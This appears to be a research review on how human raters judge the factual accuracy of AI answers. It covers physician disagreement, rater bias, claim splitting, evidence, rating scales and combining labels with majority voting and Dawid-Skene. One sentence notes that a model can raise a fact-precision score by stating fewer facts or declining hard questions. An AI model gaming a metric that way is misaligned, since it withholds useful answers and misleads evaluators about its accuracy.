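Recent medical studies have mostly compared physicians with one another and found considerable disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. Physicians, usually two per case, judged whether each answer met a particular criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5 per cent of 29,511 cases. They judged the criterion met 77 per cent of the time, so chance alone would have produced agreement in about 65 per cent of cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.37.

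In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five models' answers were correct. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians each graded the same items.

| Test | Physicians | Average agreement between two physicians | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 | about 78% | about 0.37 |
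| JHealthBench-L | 2 | not given | 0.51 |
| German clinical questions | 10 | 84% | 0.61 |

The German physicians judged correctness, while many HealthBench criteria require judging what a good answer should do. That may be why the German figure is higher, though the answers and the physicians also differed.

These figures give a rough idea of how often a single physician is wrong. Suppose that every question has a right answer, and that all physicians make independent errors at the same rate *e*. Two of them will disagree when exactly one is wrong, so

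disagreement = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

This gives an error rate of about 9 per cent in the German study and 13 per cent on HealthBench. Both are well above the 2.5 per cent that a 5-point comparison can tolerate if the errors might favour one model. The true rates would be higher if physicians make the same errors, and lower if some disagreements are matters of taste. Experts in other fields also miss things, so expert labels need auditing too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found three errors in how research papers presented their results that the human evaluator had missed.

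Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they warn that this method was too crude to rule out an effect.

### Rating work outside a contractor's field

Raters who recognize that a question needs an expert may still have to rate the answer themselves. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024) relays a TechCrunch report about contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. They had been instructed to skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 the instruction reportedly changed to "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors were now to rate the parts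 they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. That is a reasonable defence if the company keeps ratings of style and format separate from judgments of accuracy, since a contractor can tell whether a cardiology answer is well organised. But if someone later drops the raters' notes and averages the ratings, a good mark for layout would make the answer seem more medically accurate. Neither report has evidence on what Google did with the notes.

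Companies now also pay specialists to do this work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier hiring programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train and evaluate models, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. At $150 an hour, an answer that takes 20 minutes to check costs $50, so few researchers could afford to label thousands of them. High pay also gives people more reason to exaggerate their credentials, so companies still need to test applicants with questions from their field that have known answers.

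### Politics, trust and confidence

Careful raters can go wrong because of what they believe as well as what they don't know. *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct study of how raters' convictions affect fact-checking labels. In it, MTurk workers judged 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. The researchers first looked for patterns in an existing set of judgments, then registered seven predictions and tested them on 302 new workers, using professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth.

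The clearest result was that workers rated statements as truer than they were, by an average of 0.33 on a scale where false is −1, in between is 0 and true is +1. They overrated a statement more if they liked the person who made it, although the correlation was modest (0.25). More confident workers made slightly larger errors, so choosing raters for their confidence would probably make the labels worse.

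The evidence on party politics is less consistent. In the first data set, Republicans and very conservative workers overrated the truth of statements more than others did, and workers tended to be especially generous to statements that suited their own side. Since workers were too generous to all parties, the average worker was more accurate about other parties' statements. In the new data, neither workers' own party nor its match with the speaker's party made a significant difference. Draws and colleagues also cite an earlier study, involving some of the same researchers, that found political background to be the main bias. Finding no significant effect among 302 people doesn't rule out one large enough to matter on a few heated topics.

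Draws and colleagues found no significant link between trust in politics and accuracy after correcting for multiple tests, though they had expected more trusting people to be less accurate. Stronger belief in science, which they had expected to improve accuracy, was associated with slightly larger errors. That association appeared only after adjusting for the other traits, so it would be a poor basis for choosing raters.

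Politics can also affect labels through the evidence that raters choose. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could pick a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot to help check facts. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning one, as did 75.4 per cent of moderates, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

### Age and country

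The largest recent figures on demographic differences come from comparisons of chatbots. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, where all three work. Each participant held the same conversation with two unnamed models and then said which was better. The researchers ranked 28 models overall and within each demographic group. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

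The differences in ranking between age groups don't show that older and younger people disagree about what is true. Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have been asking for different things. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, so some of the variation could be chance. Participants could usually choose an overall winner, with ties in only 10 per cent of comparisons, but 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties.

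A rater's country can affect scores because raters differ in how well they read English. Karpinska and colleagues gave the same human-written stories to MTurk workers outside the main English-speaking countries, requiring the same minimum record of approved work. These workers scored the stories 3.45 for coherence, while workers in English-speaking countries gave between 3.92 and 4.11 and the teachers gave 4.38.

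People in the same country can also want very different things from an answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) showed people in five countries several answers to everyday requests, written to reflect different values. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but every country had a substantial number of people at each extreme. Recruiting equal numbers from each country would therefore not guarantee a balance of values.

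### Telling disagreements apart

Two raters may disagree about an answer because they have different information, read the question differently or want different things from the answer. The labels look the same in each case, but only the first case is a disagreement about truth.

A separate panel of physicians sorted HealthBench's health questions by the kind of uncertainty involved. The physicians who graded the answers disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information a doctor would need, compared with 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4 per cent where the medicine itself was unsettled. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit doubt even when they can't agree on the underlying facts. These categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so fixing the questions would help in some cases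 but leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

To find out why raters disagree, Karpinska and colleagues asked two of their teachers to re-rate 60 stories on which they had strongly disagreed. In about a fifth of cases, one teacher disagreed with his or her own earlier score, which had been a lapse. Other disagreements arose because a teacher lacked some general knowledge or because the instructions were unclear, for example about whether slang counts as bad grammar. After discussion, the teachers agreed on 80 per cent of the stories. They still differed on the rest because one teacher was stricter than the other.

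A researcher can have raters discuss a sample of disputed claims to find out why they disagree. If the dispute ends when both raters see the same evidence, it came from a difference in knowledge. If they discover that they were answering different questions, the researcher should rewrite the item. Raters who agree on every fact and still prefer different answers are expressing values, and their votes belong in a study of preferences. Discussion itself raises agreement, so it helps to have each rater write down a reason first.

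### Testing whether a question suits lay raters

Researchers can find out whether lay raters are good enough before they buy the full set of labels. *LongEval* suggests a method, since planting errors gave its researchers a known answer for every summary. A similar test for factual claims could work like this:

1. Take about 100 claims that resemble the real ones, including difficult ones, and have specialists establish the answers with sources.
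2. Give the claims to at least five lay raters who have passed the usual screening, with the evidence and instructions planned for the real task.
3. Have two or three other specialists judge the same claims without seeing the answers.
4. Calculate accuracy separately for true and false claims, then list every claim that most of the lay raters got wrong.
5. Give new lay raters more time or better evidence for those claims and see whether they improve.

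The list in step 4 matters as much as the average. Suppose lay raters are right 80 per cent of the time. If every claim is equally hard and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right on 94 per cent of claims. But if everyone gets the same fifth of the claims wrong, the majority will be right on only 80 per cent, however many people vote.

A question suits lay raters if their labels meet the study's error limit and the claims they get wrong have little in common. If the raters do better when given better evidence, the task needs redesigning, and hiring specialists would waste money. If they keep choosing the same wrong answers while specialists get them right, the work needs specialists. If the specialists also disagree with one another, the claim may be ambiguous or have no established answer, and in either case it shouldn't be in a truthfulness test. A sample of 100 is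 enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to confirm an error rate as low as 2 or 3 per cent.

Letting raters answer "I don't know" helps when they are aware of a gap in their knowledge, but it does little about false beliefs, because a rater who is sure of a myth has no reason to choose that answer.

### When to balance a panel

Balancing a panel means recruiting set proportions of people from different groups, such as supporters of each party. It can correct an error that one group makes more than another. It can't correct an error that every group makes. In this invented example, the figures are the share of people who call each claim true:

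| Claim | Party A's supporters | Party B's supporters | Panel with 80% from party A | Balanced panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, and flatters party A | 70% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| True, and embarrasses party A | 30% | 80% | 40% | 55% |
| False, a common medical myth | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A large panel drawn mostly from party A would get all three claims wrong by majority vote. A large balanced panel would get both political claims right, but only narrowly, and would still accept the myth. It would also get the first claim wrong if 90 per cent of party A's supporters believed it, because 55 per cent of the panel would then call it true.

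Balancing therefore makes most sense for political claims that ordinary people can check. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* describes a study in which small, politically balanced crowds agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Petrova and colleagues weighted their preference results to match census data, which gives a fairer picture of what the public likes but doesn't make the preferred answers more accurate.

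Draws and colleagues found that workers overrated the truth of statements on average, whatever their party, so balancing raters by party would not remove this error either. The Rogan–Gladen correction can adjust the overall score for it, but can't identify which individual labels are wrong.

Lay raters can't judge some technical claims even with good evidence. Those claims need an expert, but the expert doesn't always have to be the person who labels the answer. *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for judging long answers in fields such as engineering, law and medicine, uses reference answers that experts have checked. Once a cardiologist has approved a reference answer, a lay rater may be able to spot an answer that contradicts it. The rater will still struggle with claims that the reference doesn't mention, so the cardiologist should judge those.

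## Designing the question: claims, evidence and rating scales

Even a careful rater who knows the subject can give a misleading label if the question is badly designed. Researchers decide how much text each label covers, what evidence raters see and which answers they can choose. Changing any of these can change the same model's score.

### One label for a whole text

Most faithfulness benchmarks give each summary a single label. Under the usual rule, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow that rule in *Averaging Bias*. They suspected that people pass a summary when the source supports most of it.

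Their four benchmarks had no labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five open-weight language models judge each sentence against the source. The models were Qwen3 in three sizes (4B, 8B and 32B), Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The researchers then combined each model's verdicts in two ways. The minimum, which is the strict rule, is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise. The mean is the share of sentences that pass. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the mean. If people applied the strict rule, and the models were accurate enough, the human labels would correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

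On two benchmarks, the labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. Some gaps were tiny. For the largest model, the correlations with the mean and the minimum were 0.47 and 0.39 on HaluEval, but 0.41 and 0.40 on DiverSumm.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou also looked for mistaken labels directly. They called a summary suspect if its label was "faithful" but all five models flagged a sentence as unsupported. They then checked the flagged sentences by hand in up to 25 suspect summaries per benchmark.

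| Benchmark | Summaries | Average sentences | Models favouring the mean | "Faithful" summaries that were suspect | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

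HaluEval and AggreFact-Other show the clearest pattern but are the least suitable benchmarks for the test. HaluEval's faithful examples are the summaries that news sites published with their articles. Its makers assumed these were correct, so errors in them aren't good evidence of how raters judge. AggreFact-Other includes answers and other texts that software split badly, and 54 per cent of the sentences sampled from it were fragments or otherwise unclear.

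The manual review also has limits. The researchers did it themselves, on 69 summaries, and their form asked only about the flagged sentences, so the reviewer could tell how the models had labelled them. In a separate check of 492 sentences, the largest model's labels differed from the human annotator's in 10 to 14 per cent of cases, and Llama's in up to 29 per cent on one benchmark. All five models were still within the error limits the researchers had worked out for their test.

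A stronger follow-up test used 10,270 summary sentences from two other datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, in which people had labelled each sentence separately. A model split nearly every sentence into several smaller claims, about five on average, and the same five models judged those claims. In all ten comparisons, the human labels correlated better with the mean claim score than with the minimum. On TofuEval, whose labels came from experts, the largest model's correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum. The researchers reviewed 20 suspect sentences by hand and confirmed an error in nine.

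A rater who tries to apply the strict rule but overlooks many errors can produce the same pattern as averaging would, because a summary with more errors gives the rater more chances to notice one. Suppose a summary has three sentences, each with a one-in-five chance of being unsupported, and the rater misses 70 per cent of the unsupported ones. The rater's verdicts would correlate at 0.49 with the mean of the sentence labels and 0.46 with the minimum, even if those labels were perfect.

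In both cases, it helps to have raters judge each sentence and to apply the rule afterwards. *LongEval* found that raters agreed more when they judged a long summary in small units than when they rated it as a whole, though 37 of the 44 papers it surveyed rated whole summaries.

The researcher still has to choose a rule for turning sentence ratings into a verdict on the whole text. Under the strict rule, a text fails if any sentence is unsupported. If 2 per cent of a model's sentences are unsupported, and the errors are independent, 4 per cent of its two-sentence summaries and 18 per cent of its ten-sentence ones will fail, even though the average share of supported sentences is 98 per cent for both. The strict rule makes sense if readers will rely on the whole text, but it makes a model that writes more look less reliable, even when its sentences are just as accurate.

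### Splitting a text into claims

Even a single sentence can be too large a unit to rate. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They split each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the share that a chosen source supports. They decided against a "partial support" label because its definition may be subjective and lead to low agreement.

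The FActScore study evaluated biographies that three AI systems wrote of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into individual facts, and freelancers hired through Upwork corrected the splits. Other freelancers then used English Wikipedia to mark each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 facts each, and Wikipedia supported 58 per cent of them.

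Two freelancers labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of it, depending on the system. If both used the three labels in their overall proportions, kappa would be between about 0.73 and 0.93. This is much better agreement than the crowds in earlier sections reached on whole summaries or stories, but these freelancers were paid $15 to $25 an hour, and an open crowd might do worse.

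Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions fit biographies fairly well but not medical advice, where a wrong dose would lower a model's score no more than a wrong publication date. The score also doesn't account for what a text leaves out, so a model can raise it by stating fewer facts or declining hard questions.

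Splitting can also remove words that a claim needs. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that France is in Europe and, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments. A split may produce the claim that France has 64.5 million people, without the date or the exclusion. A rater who finds a total that includes the overseas departments will mark this claim false, although the original sentence was right.

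Keeping the sentence whole avoids that mistake but makes the score harsher. Suppose the text is right about everything except the year:

| What gets a separate verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole text, under the strict rule | 0% |
| The location, and the population with its year and area | 50% |
| The location, the population, the year and the area | 75% |

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger keep the population claim together with its year and area so that the checker sees the full meaning, but they score each part separately. With their largest Qwen model, their method's scores differed from the human FActScore labels by 8.2 points on average, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for two rival methods. The human labels also came from counting small facts, which may favour a method that counts similarly. Language models did the splitting and checking, so the method still needs a trial with human raters.

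Some parts of a text, such as examples and hypotheticals, aren't claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating them as checkable facts can penalise a model unfairly. Someone should remove them, and restore any missing context, before raters see the list of claims.

Raters can also split claims themselves. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators judge claims about customer-service calls, such as why a customer chose a certain health plan. Without guidance, kappa between two annotators was 0.28. It rose to 0.58 when they were given a guideline to break up each claim, find evidence for every part, and then check how the parts were related. It reached 0.82 only after the researchers dropped 84 claims that the annotators couldn't settle and kept the other 410, so the final figure describes an easier set of claims.

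### Giving raters evidence

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) asked liberal and conservative MTurk workers whether 374 news-like articles were misleading. One group only viewed the article. A second group also searched for evidence and supplied a link to the best they found. A third group reviewed links that the second group had collected.

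Both kinds of research reduced partisan disagreement, and searching brought workers' judgments closest to those of journalists. The University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023) found that a panel of 16 or more searchers matched another journalist's rating better than a panel of three journalists did. This test would not reveal a mistake that journalists share. Resnick concluded that crowd judgments may be a reasonable proxy for ground truth when a panel of journalists is too expensive, but only if the workers search first.

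In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with professional fact-checkers' verdicts taken as the truth. In the first four, encouraging people to search online raised the share who called a false or misleading article true by 6 to 7 percentage points, or about a fifth. In one of these, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading, 17.6 per cent switched to calling it true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it false or misleading.

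The effect persisted when people searched three to six months after publication, so a lack of early fact-checks can't fully explain it. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded MTurk workers' search results, and the harm was concentrated among those who got lower-quality results.

The two findings are compatible. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* reports that encouraging people to search raises their belief in both true and false news. Raters who become more willing to believe any article will judge more true articles correctly and more false ones incorrectly, and their overall accuracy could still rise if most of the articles are true. Resnick's team also compared the judgments of whole panels, while Aslett's team counted individual mistakes on false articles. A researcher who needs raters to catch rare false statements should therefore measure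 how searching affects their sensitivity. Searching may do less harm when raters check a chatbot's invented details, since few websites will repeat them.

Choosing the sources for raters avoids bad search results, but raters still have to read the sources. Kevin Roitero of the University of Udine and his colleagues tested whether a language model could shorten the reading. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), 200 people on Prolific judged 120 political statements on a six-level scale from "Pants on Fire" to "True". Half could open full web pages as evidence, and half could open summaries of those pages written by a small Llama model. The researchers treated the verdicts of PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, as correct.

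Individual raters chose the correct level 31 per cent of the time with either kind of evidence, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The summaries let raters make about 15 per cent more judgments in the same time. They also raised agreement, but this isn't necessarily a benefit, because raters who read the same summary will share any mistake in it. If the model that writes the summaries is also under test, its mistakes can end up in the reference labels.

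The experiment had no group without evidence, so it doesn't show how much either kind helped. About 85 per cent of participants in each group opened nothing beyond the first link, so the order of the sources probably matters. Showing the sources in random order would at least keep the same one from influencing every label.

### Two answers or a scale

The 31 per cent figure depends partly on the scale. Roitero and colleagues published their full counts, so the six levels can be grouped into two halves, with "Half True" in the upper one. Scored this way, individual raters were right 70 per cent of the time in both groups, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

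When researchers turn a rating scale into a yes-or-no result, their choice of dividing line can change the result even if the ratings stay the same. Raters who had full pages put 40 per cent of the statements in the lower half of the scale. Counting "Half True" as false raises that share to 58 per cent. Researchers should therefore fix the dividing line before they collect labels.

A single checkable claim rarely needs a scale with more than two levels, but researchers often use Likert scales (ordered ratings such as 1 to 5) for longer texts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, note that some people favour one part of a rating scale, such as the middle, and some want to place an item between two points. Best-worst scaling avoids both problems by having raters pick the best and worst of several items. With four items, those two choices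 determine the order of five of the six pairs.

In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues compared these methods for judging faithfulness. Three MTurk workers judged each summary. The summaries came from four models and covered 100 articles from each of two news datasets. The researchers measured agreement on individual summaries with Krippendorff's alpha. They also measured split-half reliability by splitting the workers' answers into two groups and correlating the models' scores between the groups.

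| Question | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rate each from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Pick best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Pick best and worst, and rate the gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Best–worst scaling was much more reliable than five-point ratings on CNN/DailyMail, where the models' average ratings ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02. Having to choose made workers look for differences between the nearly equal models. On XSum, where the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, the two methods were about equally reliable. With only four models, small differences in the split-half columns mean little. Tang and colleagues also had 43 workers repeat their task a week later, and the five-point ratings changed by an average of 0.92.

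Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, found a similar advantage for choosing between two answers. After they removed the Prolific workers who seemed least competent, alpha averaged 0.41 for these choices and 0.21 for four-point ratings. Workers judged qualities such as coherence and coverage. The study left out factual correctness because judging it would have required comparing each answer in depth with its sources.

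Neither study shows that the more consistent answers were more accurate. Best–worst scaling is a good way to compare similar models, but estimating how often a model is wrong requires a verdict on each statement.

### Doubts, reasons and marked passages

A "cannot tell" option can spare raters from guessing, but crowd workers rarely use it. In Resnick and colleagues' study, "not enough information" made up less than 3 per cent of answers. Three members of Gienapp's team judged 30 pairs that the crowd had found hard to decide, and they chose the neutral option more often than the crowd did. Raters may need to hear that "cannot tell" is an acceptable answer and pays the same as any other.

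An "unclear" option can also reveal faulty items. Zhang, Feng and Zhou used one in their form to find that more than half of the sampled AggreFact-Other sentences were unusable.

Asking raters for a reason makes their labels easier to check, and a link or quoted passage shows which evidence they relied on. Resnick's searchers had to both search and supply a link, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two requirements. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts marked as unsupported, three of the labels were wrong, typically because the supporting information was not on the person's own Wikipedia page.

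For longer answers, raters can mark the wrong words or correct them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, paid 40 people to correct 150 Chinese chatbot answers and treated every deletion as an error. They compared the results with an existing dataset in which other annotators had highlighted errors in the same answers. When at least half of the annotators had to agree that a token (a word or part of a word) was wrong, correcting identified an average of 269 wrong tokens per answer, compared with 195 for highlighting. Average agreement, not corrected for chance, was 0.76 for correcting and 0.46 for highlighting.

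Correcting an answer probably makes people read it more closely, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the two groups had different instructions and different tools for looking things up. People who correct an answer may also delete true statements. In one example, the chatbot named the wrong film as a director's debut and added that the film had won the Palme d'Or. The annotator deleted both statements, though the film had won the prize. More deletions therefore don't always mean that raters found more errors. Among those making corrections, using Google rather than GPT-4o to check facts made no significant difference.

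### Rewriting a poor question

Here is a poor question about the text on France:

> How accurate is this answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely)?

A better question might read:

A rating question might show raters one sentence from an answer about how many people live in France: "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Raters open the two sources provided and check the number, the year and the area covered, ignoring style and grammar. They choose "correct" if the sources support all three, "wrong" if a source contradicts at least one, "not settled" if the sources don't give enough information, or "unclear" if they can't tell what the sentence means. Raters who choose "wrong" tick each part that is wrong, and those who choose "correct" or "wrong" highlight the passages in the sources that decided it.

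The new question covers one sentence, so a true statement elsewhere in the answer can't make up for an error in this one. The sentence keeps its year and area, and the original question supplies the context. Raters tick the parts that are wrong, so the researcher can later apply either the strict rule or partial credit.

Each answer now has a stated meaning, whereas raters would have had to decide for themselves what a 3 meant. If raters choose "not settled", the researcher should find better sources, and if they choose "unclear", the researcher should rewrite or remove the sentence. The instruction to ignore style is there because MTurk workers in an earlier study gave low consistency scores to an accurate but repetitive summary.

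The researcher chooses the two sources, which avoids poor search results, and asks raters to open both because many would otherwise stop at the first. Having raters highlight a passage makes the label quick to check. Highlighting is also better than asking them to paste the passage, because if the task doesn't require pasting, pasted text can still be a warning sign of AI assistance.

A pilot should test both versions on claims with known answers and compare accuracy as well as agreement, because the Udine summaries raised agreement but not accuracy. The pilot will also show how much the better question costs. Raters in the Udine experiment spent two minutes or more on each statement. Judging by their pay, the freelancers who checked biographies spent less than half a minute per fact, presumably because one Wikipedia page answered many of the questions. Giving one rater all the claims that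 share a source could therefore save a lot of money, but that rater's mistakes will then be concentrated in one text.

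## Combining several raters' judgments

Raters disagree about some claims even when the question is clear, so researchers usually collect several judgments of each claim and merge them into one label. Merging removes a lot of error if the raters make different mistakes, but very little if they make the same ones.

### Majority voting

The simplest rule is to take the answer that most raters gave. Suppose each rater is right on 80 per cent of claims and their errors are independent. With three raters, all three are right on 51.2 per cent of claims and exactly two are right on another 38.4 per cent, so the majority is right on 89.6 per cent.

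Now suppose each rater is just as accurate as before, but all of them are wrong on the same 10 per cent of claims, perhaps because they believe the same myths. To keep the same accuracy, each must be right on eight-ninths of the other claims, where their errors are still independent.

| Raters per claim | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, shared errors on 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
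| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

When the raters share errors, adding more of them cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90 per cent, even though they agree with one another more often than independent raters do.

Majority voting can also fail to catch false statements when the raters' errors are independent. If each rater catches half of the false statements, as in an earlier example, a majority of three still catches only half. If each rater catches 30 per cent, a majority of three catches 22 per cent, and adding more raters lowers that share further.

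Requiring fewer flags to mark a statement false can reduce labelling errors. If one flag out of three is enough, raters who each catch half of the false statements together catch 87.5 per cent of them, but they also flag about 6 per cent of the true statements. This rule cuts the share of wrong labels from 10 to 7 per cent when a fifth of the statements are false, but raises it from 0.6 to 6 per cent when only 1 per cent are false. The best cut-off therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, which is usually what the researcher is trying to measure.

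### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their motivating example was patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* presents software for the method and uses it to combine anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health.

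Here is a tiny invented dataset in which five raters judge six claims:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 | Claim 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A** | true | false | true | false | false | true |
| **Rater B** | true | false | true | false | false | true |
| **Rater C** | false | true | true | false | false | false |
| **Rater D** | true | false | false | true | false | false |
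| **Rater E** | false | false | true | false | true | false |

A simplified version of the method gives each rater a single accuracy and assumes that true and false are equally likely before anyone votes.

1. Guess the labels by majority vote. Claims 1 and 3 come out true and the rest false, including claim 6, by three votes to two.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy against those guesses. A and B match on five claims out of six, while C, D and E each match on four.
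3. Reweight the votes. A rater who is right five times out of six gives odds of 5 to 1 for their answer, and one who is right four times out of six gives 2 to 1. On claim 6, the votes for "true" multiply to 5 × 5 = 25 and the votes for "false" to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The probability that the claim is true is 25/33, or 76 per cent, so its label changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the first guesses. The estimated accuracy of A and B rises to 93 per cent, that of the others falls to between 53 and 55 per cent, and the probability that claim 6 is true rises to 99 per cent.

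If the researcher continues, the method eventually treats A and B as perfect and the other three as guessing, but six claims are far too few to justify that much confidence.

The full method also estimates how common each answer is, and keeps separate error rates for true and false claims. It therefore gives no weight to a rater who always answers "true", and can account for raters who miss many false statements but rarely flag true ones. If a fifth of statements are false and the raters are those who catch half of them, a statement that one rater flags and two pass has a 62 per cent chance of being false. Majority voting would pass it, but Dawid–Skene would mark it false if its estimated error rates were correct.

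### When raters share a mistake or a source

The method rates A and B as reliable because they always agree, but it doesn't account for why they agree. If both had copied from the same chatbot, the table and the result would be the same, even if claim 6 were false and the other three raters were right about it.

The damage is greater when the copiers are in the majority. Suppose three of five raters copy every answer from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time, while the other two work independently and are right 85 per cent of the time. The copiers always form the majority, so the majority labels are 70 per cent accurate. Dawid–Skene starts from those labels and calculates that the copiers match all of them, while the independent raters match only 64 per cent. It therefore keeps the same labels, assigns them near certainty, and ranks the independent raters lowest, so a researcher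 who used its estimates to drop the two weakest raters would drop the two most accurate.

Known-answer items can fix this if the researcher estimates each rater's accuracy from those items alone. The estimates would be 70 per cent for the copiers and 85 per cent for the honest raters, so the two honest raters would overrule the three copiers whenever the honest raters agreed with each other. The labels would then be about 90 per cent accurate. Supplying known answers for 50 of 1,000 claims and running the method on all of them would barely help, because the copiers' perfect agreement on the other 950 would outweigh the evidence against them.

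If every rater believes the same myth, no reweighting can help, because nobody gave the right answer.

### Crowds compared with fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence for crowds. Facebook supplied articles that its software had selected for being widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers, hired through Upwork, spent up to half an hour researching each of 207 articles. The crowd was 1,128 MTurk workers, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Half also saw the publisher's name.

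All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49 per cent of articles, and their accuracy ratings correlated with one another at an average of 0.62. Ratings from a politically balanced crowd of eight who saw the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than the correlation among the fact-checkers. With a crowd of 22, the correlation rose to 0.66. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

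That comparison flatters the crowd a little, because averaging three fact-checkers cancels out some of their individual errors. If the three are equally good, a fourth of the same quality would correlate with their average at about

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72

By this standard, a crowd of 22 comes close to matching one professional. The crowd also did best on the easier articles. When a crowd of 26 rated one true article and one that wasn't, it rated the true one higher at least 90 per cent of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74 to 78 per cent if they had disagreed. Individual members were often wrong even when the crowd did well.

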